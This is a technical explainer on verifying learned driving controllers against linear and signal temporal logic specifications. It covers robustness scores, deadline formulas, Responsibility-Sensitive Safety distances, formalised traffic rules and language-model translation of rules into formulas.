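# Verifying learned driving controllers against signal temporal logic and linear temporal logic specifications

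## What is being checked, and the two logics

A learned driving controller is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes measurements of the car and surrounding traffic and returns a steering, throttle or braking command. Engineers train it on recorded human driving or by trial and error in a simulator. They don't write its braking rule themselves, and they can't tell from the network's weights when it will brake too late. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Driving requirements usually involve time. For example, the car must restore a lost following gap soon, or stay put until a crossing is clear. Temporal logics are formal languages for such requirements. The two relevant here are linear temporal logic (LTL), which expresses the order of events, and signal temporal logic (STL), which can also express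 deadlines and measured quantities.

### The closed loop

A controller alone has no behaviour over time. It maps one observation to one command, and whether the command was a good one depends on what the car and its neighbours do next. The thing to verify is therefore the controller together with a plant model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the command. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, write the pair as

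s(k+1) = f(s(k), u(k)),  u(k) = network(s(k))

where s(k) is the state at time step k (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds), u(k) is the command and f is the plant model. Run together, each feeding the other at every step, the two form the closed loop. One starting state s(0) fixes everything that follows, and the sequence s(0), s(1), …, s(K) is a trace. This form has no room for chance. If the verifier does not know how hard another driver will brake, that unknown has to go into the starting state as an extra number, or f needs a further input.

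The plant model can be almost anything computable. It may come from the laws of physics or be a neural network fitted to recorded data, which is common when nobody has usable equations. Physical equations normally run in continuous time, so the engineer first converts them to discrete time steps, for instance by holding the command constant between samples. Hashemi and colleagues state that their results apply to the discrete-time version, and that behavior between samples needs a separate error analysis.

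Given a set I of allowed starting states and a formula φ, the verification problem is to show that every trace starting in I satisfies φ. I is usually infinite because it covers ranges of speeds, distances and so on, so running many simulations cannot prove that every trace satisfies φ.

Many of the methods also require the network to use a particular activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result v. ReLU returns max(v, 0), so positive values pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. Fixing which neurons are positive reduces the network to a single linear formula, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. This makes exact analysis possible in principle, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and zero outputs, so the analysis requires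 a lot of computation in practice.

### Linear temporal logic

LTL comes from work on software. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) deals with programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so cannot be judged correct by their final output. Pnueli modelled a system as a set of states, a starting state and a relation listing which state can follow which. He noted that the model would also fit programs for driving robots, provided they evolve in discrete steps. He focused on two kinds of requirement. An invariance must hold throughout every run, while an eventuality requires that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. He expressed them with two operators, G for always and F for eventually.

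Present-day LTL adds two more, next (X) and until (U). Its formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | φ → φ | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ

in which p is a predicate, true or false in each single state, and ¬, ∧, ∨ and → are "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The temporal operators have these meanings on an infinite trace:

| Formula | Holds at step k when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at step k+1 | the pump runs on the next step |
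| F p | p holds at step k or some later step | the printer gets to the job sooner or later |
| G p | p holds at step k and every later step | the tank never overflows |
| p U q | q holds at some step j ≥ k, and p holds at every step from k to j−1 | the oven stays locked until it is cool |

People tend to miss that the until operator requires the oven to become cool at some point. If the oven stays hot and locked forever, the formula is false.

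Operators can be nested. For example, G(request → F grant) requires a grant after every request, and G F p requires p to recur forever. Pnueli also mentioned a fairness requirement that a later request by user B should not overtake an earlier one by user A, but he left it outside his two simple cases. The until operator easily expresses this requirement by ruling out a grant to B until there is a grant to A.

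He also left out timing. He considered whether a system responds "within 10 ms or 10 seconds" to be a separate kind of question, about amounts of time rather than the order of events. Most driving requirements are of this kind.

There is a workaround, which is to count steps. "p within 3 steps" becomes

p ∨ Xp ∨ XXp ∨ XXXp

and Nenzi (2019), in *Signal Temporal Logic*, a set of university lecture slides, does the same for a weather requirement, that the temperature stay between 60 and 75 degrees for the next three days: X(p ∧ q) ∧ XX(p ∧ q) ∧ XXX(p ∧ q), with p for "below 75" and q for "above 60". Three days is fine. A deadline of 2 seconds on a system sampled every 0.01 seconds is 200 steps, so the last term alone has 200 nested X's, and the formula written out flat has 20,100 of them. Factoring it as p ∨ X(p ∨ X(p ∨ …)) brings the count back to 200, which is still not something a person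 can check by eye. Worse, the formula depends on the sampling rate. Halve the rate and the same requirement needs a different formula.

The other limitation of LTL is that p can only be true or false, so "below 75 degrees" is equally true at 74.9 and at 20.

### Metric and signal temporal logic

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to the temporal operators. For example, *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) uses the formula G(problem → F≤5min repair) to require that every problem is followed by a repair within five minutes. MTL's predicates are still true-or-false labels.

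STL, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, keeps the intervals and builds its predicates from real-valued measurements:

φ ::= μ(s) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | φ → φ | F[a,b] φ | G[a,b] φ | φ U[a,b] φ

Here μ is a function that maps the state to a single number, and c is a threshold. The times in [a,b] are relative to the time of evaluation, so F[2,5] p, evaluated at time 10, means that p holds at some time between 12 and 15. G[2,5] p means that p holds throughout that interval. p U[2,5] q means that q holds at some time in the interval and p holds from time 10 until then. The grammar could omit F and G, since F[a,b] φ is short for "true U[a,b] φ" and G[a,b] φ is short for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ.

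A later overview of the logic by its inventors, Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, has a good example of what nesting buys. A circuit's signal x must always stay within 6 of zero, and whenever a trigger rises, x must settle: within 600 time units it has to come within 1 of zero and remain there for at least 300. In STL:

G( |x| < 6 ∧ (trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)) )

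The subformula G[0,300] (|x| < 1) is true at a given moment if |x| stays below 1 for the next 300 time units. The F in front of it requires such a moment to occur within 600 time units after the trigger.

Papers differ in how they measure the time windows in STL formulas, so readers should check what the windows count. Maler and Ničković use continuous time. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for STL, counts time steps, as do Hashemi and colleagues. The window [0,2] may therefore mean two seconds or two samples. Whether a formula is true can also depend on when the system is observed. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which a system stays in one state until time 3.2 and then jumps to another, c. The formula "within 2 time units there is a moment from which c eventually follows" is true if the system is observed continuously but false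 if it is observed only when it jumps, because no jump occurs in the first 2 units. Similarly, checking a sampled driving trace will miss any violation that begins and ends between two samples.

On sampled traces, LTL can in principle express nearly everything that STL with bounded windows can, given labels for the inequalities, because a window measured in steps can be written as nested X ("next") operators. STL's advantages are formulas short enough to read and thresholds that a tool can compute with.

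### STL robustness

Because the predicates compare numbers, a trace can have a score as well as a verdict. Fainekos and Pappas developed this idea for MTL in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler recast it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), in the form that most later work uses. The score is called STL robustness, written ρ, and is distinct from a network's resistance to perturbed inputs, which is also called robustness.

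The rules replace "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum. The examples in the table use a greenhouse whose temperature T is 58, 63, 70, 74 and 71 degrees at steps 0 to 4, and every value is for k = 0.

| Formula | ρ at step k | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| μ(s) ≥ c | μ(s(k)) − c | T ≥ 60 gives −2 |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, k) | ¬(T ≥ 60) gives 2 |
| φ ∧ ψ | min(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k)) | T ≥ 60 ∧ T ≤ 75 gives min(−2, 17) = −2 |
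| φ ∨ ψ | max(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k)) | T ≥ 60 ∨ T ≤ 75 gives max(−2, 17) = 17 |
| G[a,b] φ | minimum of ρ(φ, k′) over k′ from k+a to k+b | G[1,4] (T ≤ 75) gives min(12, 5, 1, 4) = 1 |
| F[a,b] φ | maximum of ρ(φ, k′) over k′ from k+a to k+b | F[0,3] (T ≥ 70) gives max(−12, −7, 0, 4) = 4 |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | maximum, over k′ from k+a to k+b, of min( ρ(ψ, k′), lowest ρ(φ, k″) for k″ from k to k′−1 ) | (T ≤ 75) U[0,3] (T ≥ 70) gives 4 |

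An implication φ → ψ is ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its score is max(−ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k)).

For each candidate step k′ at which ψ might come true, the rule in the until row takes the smaller of the margin by which ψ holds at k′ and the smallest margin by which φ held before k′. The score is the largest of these values across all candidate steps. In the greenhouse example, step 3 gives the largest value. T ≥ 70 holds there by 4 degrees, and T ≤ 75 held by 17, 12 and 5 degrees on the steps before, so the score is min(4, 5) = 4.

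Authors disagree on whether φ must still hold at the step where ψ takes over. Hashemi and colleagues require φ only through the step before, as the table does. Kapoor and colleagues include the step where ψ takes over, so the same greenhouse trace scores 1 under their rule, since T ≤ 75 holds by only 1 degree at step 3. Maler and Ničković exempt both that step and the first one. On some traces the choice changes the sign of the score, so two tools can give opposite verdicts on one formula without either having a bug.

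Hashemi and colleagues leave negation (¬) out of their grammar by pushing it down to the predicates, where it only flips an inequality. This requires one more operator, release (R), the dual of until (U), defined by φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). Their printed rule for release swaps the two sub-formulas, so an implementer is better off deriving the rule from this identity.

A trace satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is exactly zero, the trace may or may not satisfy the formula, because "≥" and ">" produce the same score. In the greenhouse, for example, F[0,2] (T ≥ 70) is true and F[0,2] (T > 70) is false, but both score 0. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this problem in their statement of the verification problem by requiring ρ to be strictly positive at step 0 for every starting state in I, which is slightly stronger than requiring satisfaction.

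The size of ρ gives a margin. Donzé and Maler state a theorem that if a trace scores r, any other trace whose predicate values differ from it by less than |r| at every moment has the same verdict. Since G[1,4] (T ≤ 75) scores 1, a thermometer that is always accurate to within less than a degree cannot have turned a violation into a pass. The real margin may be larger than the score. For example, (T ≥ 60) ∨ ¬(T ≥ 60) is true of every trace but scores 0 when T is exactly 60. The score also depends on units, because a minimum over degrees and percent humidity compares quantities with no common scale. Rescaling one of them changes the score but not its sign.

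The margin has a more serious weakness for deadlines, as Donzé and Maler point out. Under F[a,b] (x > 0), three signals with the same peak height get the same score, even if one is positive for most of the window, one has a single short spike, and one rises just before the window closes. A slight delay would make the last signal violate the formula, but its score does not reflect this. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Hashemi and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues both use the margin, so a high score from their tools on a "within 2 seconds" requirement does not mean that the system acted with time to spare.

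Training methods also use the same table, smoothing its minima and maxima to get useful gradients, and reachability methods evaluate it on whole sets of states rather than single traces.

### The horizon

How long must a trace be before the table can be filled in? Hashemi and colleagues define the horizon H recursively:

- H = 0 for a predicate, and ¬φ has the same horizon as φ
- H(φ ∧ ψ) = H(φ ∨ ψ) = max(H(φ), H(ψ))
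- H(G[a,b] φ) = H(F[a,b] φ) = b + H(φ)
- H(φ U[a,b] ψ) = b + max(H(φ), H(ψ))

The settling part of the circuit example, F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1), has a horizon of 600 + 300 + 0 = 900. The full formula has no finite horizon because its outer G has no window. If the outer G is replaced with G[0,5000] and the trigger's rise is treated as a predicate, the horizon is 5,900.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the horizon. Checking a formula with horizon K requires the states s(0) to s(K), which means K passes through the controller and K through the plant model, each feeding the next. With samples every 0.01 seconds, the 2-second deadline alone requires 200 passes through the controller and 200 through the plant model. The horizon also limits what the proof covers. Verifying G[0,5000] in place of G proves nothing about step 5,001 without a further argument.

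### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider divided requirements into two classes, safety and liveness. A safety property, such as "the tank never overflows", forbids some bad thing. If the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property, such as "the printer eventually prints the job", requires some good thing. No partial run can violate it, because the good thing could still happen later, even if the job has already waited an hour.

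Adding a deadline changes "eventually" from a liveness property to a safety property. Consider F[0,3] p on a trace where p is false at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. Those four states refute the requirement. They don't refute F p without a window, and no finite trace can, because p could still become true later. In contrast, a single state where p is false refutes G p, but no finite trace can confirm it.

Proving or refuting an unbounded "eventually" requires reasoning about infinite runs. Pnueli showed how to do this for systems with finitely many states. To check G(p → F q), his method treats the states as a graph, removes every state where q holds, and searches for an infinite path from a remaining state where p holds. The path must also not starve any process forever. The requirement fails exactly when such a path exists. A car's speed and position take infinitely many values, so applying this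 method requires first building a finite abstraction of the car. This is a large part of why researchers working on neural controllers tend to settle for bounded time windows.

Software can hide the distinction because a tool that receives a finite recording and a formula with no time window must adopt some convention about the end of the recording. Maler and Ničković require the second operand of an until formula to become true before the signal ends. Kapoor and colleagues treat a missing window as the length of the input. Under either convention, a result of "false" for F p means only that p did not happen during the recording, and p could still have happened later.

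### Four kinds of evidence

People say that they have "verified" or "checked" a controller after doing quite different things.

A proof covers every trace from the starting set I, including those that were never simulated. One way to prove a requirement, used by Hashemi and colleagues, is to compute a set of numbers guaranteed to contain the robustness of every trace from I. If the lowest number in the set is positive, the requirement holds. But the computed set can be wider than the true range, because the tool rounds outwards to save computation. If the true robustness runs from 0.1 to 3 and the tool returns the range from −0.2 to 3, the requirement holds, but the result doesn't prove it because the range includes negative values.

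A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict when there is one. The tool that rounds outwards is sound but incomplete. Soundness is the property that matters for safety, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Hashemi and colleagues achieve both for ReLU controllers with linear or ReLU plant models by computing the range exactly. This completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, so in practice the verifier may run out of either before reaching a verdict. Any proof is also about the plant model f, so if f predicts stronger braking than the car can deliver, a property proved for the model may be false of the car.

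Falsification is the search for one trace that violates the formula, often using the robustness score to guide the search towards traces closer to violation. One violating trace proves that the model does not satisfy the formula, and engineers can replay it to see what went wrong. A search that finds nothing does not guarantee correctness, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. It may be mildly reassuring if the search was a good one, but nobody can quantify that reassurance.

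Statistical methods can bound the probability of a violation. They draw starting states at random, run the loop and count violations. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance that n independent runs all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is just under 5%, so 3,000 runs without a violation support the claim "fewer than one violation per thousand" at 95% confidence. Supporting a bound of one per million takes about 3 million such runs. *RobTL* (2022), a paper on temporal logic for systems under uncertainty, describes the wider family of methods, which includes probabilistic versions of LTL, MTL and STL. These methods need either a full specification of the system or a way to simulate it. The guarantee holds for the distribution that the starting states came from, and the controller could still fail every time from a small cluster of states. Donzé and Maler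 note that an individual trace either satisfies a formula or does not, and that a probability only makes sense for a set of traces.

Runtime monitoring evaluates the formula on one trace, either recorded or live. Maler and Ničković treat the system as a black box and say that the method catches faults but does not guarantee that the system is correct. A live monitor has only the trace so far, so it may have to wait until step 3 to decide F[0,3] p. In a simulation, it can still save computing time by aborting a run at the first violation. In a moving car, a true-or-false verdict may come too late to act on, which is one reason to have the monitor report a running estimate of the robustness. Because it needs no plant model, a monitor in the car can also detect violations that a proof about f ruled out.

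## Writing a driving requirement with a deadline

The requirement "If the gap to the car in front gets too small, restore it quickly" can't be verified until someone specifies how small is too small, when the gap counts as restored, and how quickly this must happen. These choices need as much scrutiny as the neural network, because a verifier checks only the formula it is given, and a careless formula can be satisfied by a bad controller or impossible for any controller to satisfy.

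### From sentence to formula

Hashemi and colleagues use a version of this requirement for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car when there is slower traffic ahead:

G[0,50]( gap < 10 + 1.4v → F[0,3] gap > 12 + 1.4v )

The gap is the lead car's position minus the controlled car's position, in metres, and v is the controlled car's speed in metres per second.

Both predicates compare the gap with a threshold that grows with the speed v, because a fixed distance would be wrong at most speeds. The term 1.4v is the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. The trigger, gap < 10 + 1.4v, fires below 52 m at 30 m/s and below 24 m at 10 m/s. The response threshold is 2 m higher. If the two thresholds were equal, a gain of one millimetre would count as a recovery, and the car could stay near the boundary and set off the trigger repeatedly.

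Next, the deadline and the time step have to be chosen together. Here a step is 0.1 s, so [0,3] is a deadline of 0.3 s and [0,50] covers 5 s of driving. The window [0,3] contains four samples because it includes the one at which the trigger fires. A deadline that isn't a whole number of steps should be rounded down. For example, 0.25 s becomes [0,2], since [0,3] would pass a car that was late. If a condition must hold for a certain duration, that duration should be rounded up. The horizon of the whole formula is 50 + 3 = 53 steps.

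Many driving rules require a response within a set time after a trigger. *ProbGuard* (2025), a paper on predicting violations, restricts its traffic laws to formulas of the form G(trigger → F[0,K] response). It turns each formula into a small state machine that stays idle until the trigger occurs and enters a permanent violation state if the deadline passes without a response.

### The score by hand

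Gap and speed always appear together in this formula, so one number, q = gap − 1.4v, can replace both. The trigger becomes q < 10 and the response becomes q > 12. Suppose q is 11, 10.5, 9.6, 10.4, 11.3 and 12.4 at steps 0 to 5. These six samples are enough to evaluate G[0,2](q < 10 → F[0,3] q > 12), which checks the requirement at starting times 0 to 2.

The score at each starting step is the larger of q − 10 at that step and the highest value of q − 12 in the window.

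| Starting step | q − 10 | Highest q − 12, 3-step deadline | Score | Highest q − 12, 2-step deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

The outer G takes the lowest score, so the trace passes with +0.4 under a 3-step deadline and fails with −0.4 under a 2-step deadline.

The −0.4 measures how far q dipped below 10 at step 2, not how late the car was. At step 4, the last one that the shorter deadline allows, q was still 0.7 m short of 12, but taking the maximum leaves only the smaller shortfall. A search or training method that follows this score will therefore push the controller to avoid the trigger rather than to recover faster, which is often what one wants from a cruise controller.

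### Whether a car can meet the deadline

In that trace, q rises by 2.8 m in 0.3 s. Could a real car do this?

Suppose the lead car holds its speed, the own car approaches it at a closing speed of c, and the own car then brakes at a constant b. After t seconds the own car is slower by bt, which raises q by 1.4bt. Braking also adds bt²/2 to the gap, while the initial closing speed takes away ct. So

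rise in q = 1.4bt + bt²/2 − ct

which at t = 0.3 is 0.465b − 0.3c. A car that has just tripped the trigger needs a rise of 2 m. At equal speeds (c = 0) this takes braking of 4.3 m/s², which is firm. At a closing speed of 5 m/s it takes 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop on a dry road. The made-up trace needs 6.0 m/s² even at equal speeds.

Of the 2 m recovered at equal speeds, only 0.2 m is extra space between the cars. The other 1.8 m comes from the threshold dropping as the car slows down.

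The calculation also assumes that the brakes respond instantly. In the equations that Hashemi and colleagues used to generate training data for their plant model, acceleration lags the command, completing only 45% of the commanded change in 0.3 s. With this lag, if the car was not yet braking, the controller would have to command about 18 m/s² of braking at equal speeds, which is more than any ordinary car can achieve. If it commands 4 m/s², the recovery takes about 0.7 s at equal speeds and 1.8 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s, so a reasonable deadline for this car would be between 7 and 18 steps.

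If an engineer skips this arithmetic, the verifier will correctly report a violation, and the engineer may then spend weeks retraining the network even though it didn't cause the violation.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Hashemi and colleagues did prove the formula, deadline and all. How can that be?

The computed robustness over all starting states runs from 15.9 to 38.5. If the trigger fired at some step, q − 10 would be negative there, so a score of 15.9 or more would have to come from the response, with q reaching at least 27.9 within 0.3 s. That rise of 18 m would take braking of about 38 m/s², so the trigger almost certainly never fires. This is not surprising, because the starting gaps are between 79 and 100 m and the trigger distance at the starting speed is about 52 m. The requirement is vacuously satisfied, meaning it holds only because its "if" part never happens.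 The proof establishes that the car keeps its distance from these starting states, which is a good property, but it doesn't show how the controller recovers a lost gap. The vacuity also hid the unrealistic deadline.

An easy test for vacuity is to use the verifier to try to prove G[0,50](gap ≥ 10 + 1.4v), which means that the trigger never fires. If the proof succeeds, the original formula is vacuous and the starting set should be widened, for instance to gaps of 45 to 60 m at 30 m/s.

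Requiring the gap to recover within a deadline also does not rule out collisions, because the formula constrains the gap at only one instant in the window. Plant models of this kind usually don't represent crashes, so the simulated cars can pass through each other. With a deadline of several seconds, a car could run half a metre into the lead car, brake to a standstill, let the lead car pull away and still satisfy the formula. Collision avoidance needs its own conjunct, G(no collision). If both positions refer to the centres of the cars, the bumpers touch when the gap is about 5 m, so the conjunct should use that threshold rather than 0.

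A third mistake is to write only F when the condition must also keep holding after it is reached. A single sample above 12 satisfies F[0,3](q > 12). If q repeats the sequence 9.6, 11, 12.1, the gap is too small every third step, yet the car meets every deadline because each trigger starts a new one. If the gap should stay restored for a second, the response has to be F[0,3] G[0,10](q > 12), which raises the horizon from 53 to 63 steps.

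Violations can also occur between samples. For the collision conjunct, adding a margin to the required gap rules these out. If the speeds of the two cars never differ by more than R, then between two samples Δ seconds apart the gap can dip at most RΔ/2 below the smaller of the two sampled values. With R = 30 m/s and Δ = 0.1 s, this is 1.5 m, so proving that the gap exceeds 6.5 m at every sample guarantees that it exceeds 5 m at all times. The "eventually" part needs no margin, because any sample that satisfies it is an actual time at which the gap was restored. The trigger does need one, because q can drop below 10 and recover between samples.

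Finally, the formula contains no assumptions about other drivers, so all of those assumptions are in the plant model. In Hashemi and colleagues' model, the lead car always settles into braking at about 2 m/s². Only its starting position and speed vary, so a proof that uses this model doesn't cover a lead car that brakes at 6 m/s².

One repair is to treat the lead car's braking as an unknown input, as described earlier. Another is to put the assumption in the formula, as G A → G B, where A means that the lead car brakes within its limit and B means that the own car does what is required of it. But if the own car violates B at step 10 and the lead car violates A at step 40, then G A is false and the formula is true despite the earlier violation. The release operator R prevents this, because (¬A) R B requires B to hold up to and including the first step at which A fails.

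### A trigger distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The distance 10 + 1.4v doesn't depend on the lead car's speed or either car's brakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, accounts for both. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logical foundations, RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive, and a car that meets those conditions provably avoids collisions.

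The derivation for one car following another assumes the worst case. The lead car, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes at B. The following car, travelling at speed v, takes time r to respond and may be accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder.

- During the response time, the own car covers vr + ar²/2 and reaches a speed of v + ar.
- Braking from that speed takes a further (v + ar)²/(2b).
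- The lead car meanwhile stops after w²/(2B).

The own car must come to rest behind the lead car, so the gap at the start has to be at least

d = vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative.

If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance for a response time of 0.5 s is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m. A response time of 1 s raises it to 111 m.

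The cruise-control trigger at this speed is 52 m. Whether that is long enough depends on the brakes. With a response time of 0.5 s, 52 m is enough if the own car can be relied on to brake at 5.3 m/s² or more, and 21 m is enough if it can match the lead car's 8 m/s². Most of the 83 m comes from the pessimistic assumption that the own car brakes half as hard as the lead car. A verifier cannot check whether this assumption is reasonable, so somebody has to justify the values of a, b, B and r with data from real cars and roads.

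Switching to the RSS distance would also make the requirement less likely to hold vacuously. In the cruise-control example, a car that started at the shortest gap, 79 m, and held its speed of 30 m/s would trip the RSS trigger just over a second into the run.

One technical obstacle is that d contains squared speeds, while Hashemi and colleagues require predicates to be linear in the state. A linear trigger that errs on the early side gets around this. When both speeds are between 20 and 30 m/s and r is 0.5 s,

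7.125v − 3.125w − 35.2

is never less than d and exceeds it by less than 5 m. It comes from replacing the curve in v with a straight line between its endpoints and the curve in w with its tangent at 25 m/s.

### RSS in signal temporal logic

The RSS distance supplies the trigger, but RSS prescribes a different response from the cruise-control formula. RSS sets a deadline for the car to start braking, not for restoring the gap, and requires the car to keep braking until the gap is safe again. This avoids the feasibility problem because a car with working brakes can always brake at 4 m/s², whereas how fast the gap recovers depends partly on the lead car.

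Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, put RSS into STL. They found that checking recorded traffic against the formulas is efficient even in heavy traffic, and that violations were infrequent for the data and parameters they chose. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, use a slightly modified encoding to test a simulated car. Stripped down to a single lane, the rule amounts to

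G( safe ∧ X ¬safe → X( (safe R[0,r) accel ≤ a) ∧ (safe R[r,∞) accel ≤ −b) ) )

where "safe" means that the gap is at least the RSS distance. When the gap goes from safe to unsafe, the car must not accelerate harder than a during the response time, and after that it must brake at b or more. Either duty ends as soon as the gap is safe again. The 2020 paper uses a variant of R that lifts the duty on that very step, where the standard operator would still demand braking for one more sample.

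The full version adds sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines what a car must do. A car that is too close behind another in the same lane has to brake, while a car that drifts towards a neighbour has to stop drifting. The full version also covers situations that become unsafe in both directions at once and situations that are unsafe from the start. The single-lane formula above omits the case of an unsafe start. A trace that begins with the cars too close never passes from safe to unsafe, so the formula is vacuously true of it.

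The 2020 experiment shows how much the choice of formula matters. It simulated 1,000 random ten-second scenes on a three-lane highway, with two other cars moving at random, and evaluated the same traces against two formulas, RSS and a plain "never get too close".

| | RSS satisfied | RSS violated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula satisfied | 387 | 19 |
| Plain formula violated | 384 | 210 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues regard the 384 scenes where only the plain formula failed as uninteresting, because the car under test had followed the rules. They treat the 19 where only RSS failed as near misses worth a closer look. In one scene, RSS failed because the car accelerated too hard during its response time, although it braked properly once it detected the car in front.

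The experiment's braking values weaken this comparison. The experiment allowed the own car to brake at 4 m/s² but assumed that the lead car brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s². With both cars at the test's target speed of 25 m/s, the distance formula above then gives a safe distance of zero. The formula compares the places where the two cars stop, which is valid only if the lead car brakes at least as hard as the own car. Otherwise the cars are closest while both are still moving, and accounting for this gives a required gap of about 5 m. According to the paper, the values were picked for demonstration, but some of the 384 scenes may count as safe only because of them. In 158 of the 229 RSS violations, the worst-violated condition was a sideways one.

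The plain formula, as printed, also has a problem. It joins the conditions for the two neighbouring cars with "and", so it forbids being too close to both at once but allows being too close to one. The "and" is probably a misprint, given that 594 scenes violated the formula, but a verifier would not detect this kind of error.

Arechiga's *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) uses STL to write contracts between road users. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, summarises these contracts as guaranteeing collision-free traffic if everybody follows them. Human drivers are not bound by the contracts, so such a proof can more readily establish who would be at fault in a crash than rule the crash out.

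### Traffic law as formulas

Physics determines a safe distance once the parameters are fixed. Legal requirements are harder to formalize because they can use imprecise terms. German traffic regulations, for example, require drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed and to leave a "sufficient" distance.

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translate the text of a traffic rule into LTL. They first split the rule into a premise and a conclusion, or use "always" if there is no premise. They then find the exceptions, negate them and add them to the premise. Finally, they break both parts down into predicates. The resulting formula has the form G(premise → conclusion).

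Their rule against passing on the right shows where the effort goes. The basic rule is one line, but the law makes exceptions for acceleration lanes, lanes that branch off, dense traffic and built-up areas, and the last exception does not apply on motorways. The premise therefore becomes

¬branching lane ∧ ¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)

The paper prints this without the brackets. Because "and" conventionally binds tighter than "or", the printed premise is true everywhere on a motorway. The rule therefore forbids cars in an acceleration lane from passing on the right, which the law expressly allows.

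The predicates need numerical thresholds, which the law often doesn't specify. A court had ruled that a truck needs a speed advantage of 10 km/h to overtake, so Esterle and colleagues used this value for cars as well. No value existed for "dense traffic", so they chose at least eight vehicles within 20 m.

One study formalised six rules for dual carriageways. Two ban passing on the right and accelerating while being overtaken. The other four require a safe distance to the car ahead, a safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes, a speed advantage when overtaking, and the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends. The study then checked how often human drivers broke these rules in recorded merging traffic from Germany and China.

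| Rule | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance to the car ahead | violated about 8% of the time | about 4% of the time |
| Safe distance behind when changing lanes | about 1 in 4 lane changes | about 1 in 4 lane changes |
| Zipper merge | about 1% of vehicles | more than 2% of vehicles |

The study measured violations both as a share of the whole recording and as a share of the time during which the premise was true. The two figures differ hugely for lane changes, because a lane change triggers the rule for only an instant. The share of the whole recording is therefore close to zero, and almost everyone seems to obey the rule. This is a statistical form of the vacuity problem. Recorded traffic is also a decent test of the formula, because if nearly every human driver violates a rule, the formalisation is probably wrong.

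LTL has no clock, so the only time value in these rules is the one-second reaction time inside the safe-distance predicate. Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic instead. In 2020 they formalised interstate driving rules, drawing on the German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, as Mehdipour and colleagues report. They later extended this to urban intersections, including right of way and traffic lights, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025).

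Little of this work has been used in verification. Mehdipour and colleagues found that every paper in their review that formally verified a driving system checked only that something bad, such as a collision or leaving the lane, never happens. Rules with deadlines appeared mostly in work on monitoring and planning.

### Translation by language models

Formalising a traffic code by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried using language models. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, collected 50 traffic rules with matching MTL formulas. They gave each model two worked examples and a list of allowed operators, ran every translation five times and took the majority answer.

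GPT-4 got 72.9% right when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and 43.8% when they did not. These match 35 and 21 out of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two used as examples. GPT-3.5 reached 66.7% with reasoning, and the best open model reached 50%. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

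All of GPT-4's translations were grammatical MTL. Most of its mistakes were wrong logical connectives, and wrong predicates were the next most common. A wrong formula that parses looks just like a correct one, and a verifier can prove that a controller satisfies it. The system is intended as an assistant whose output a person checks.

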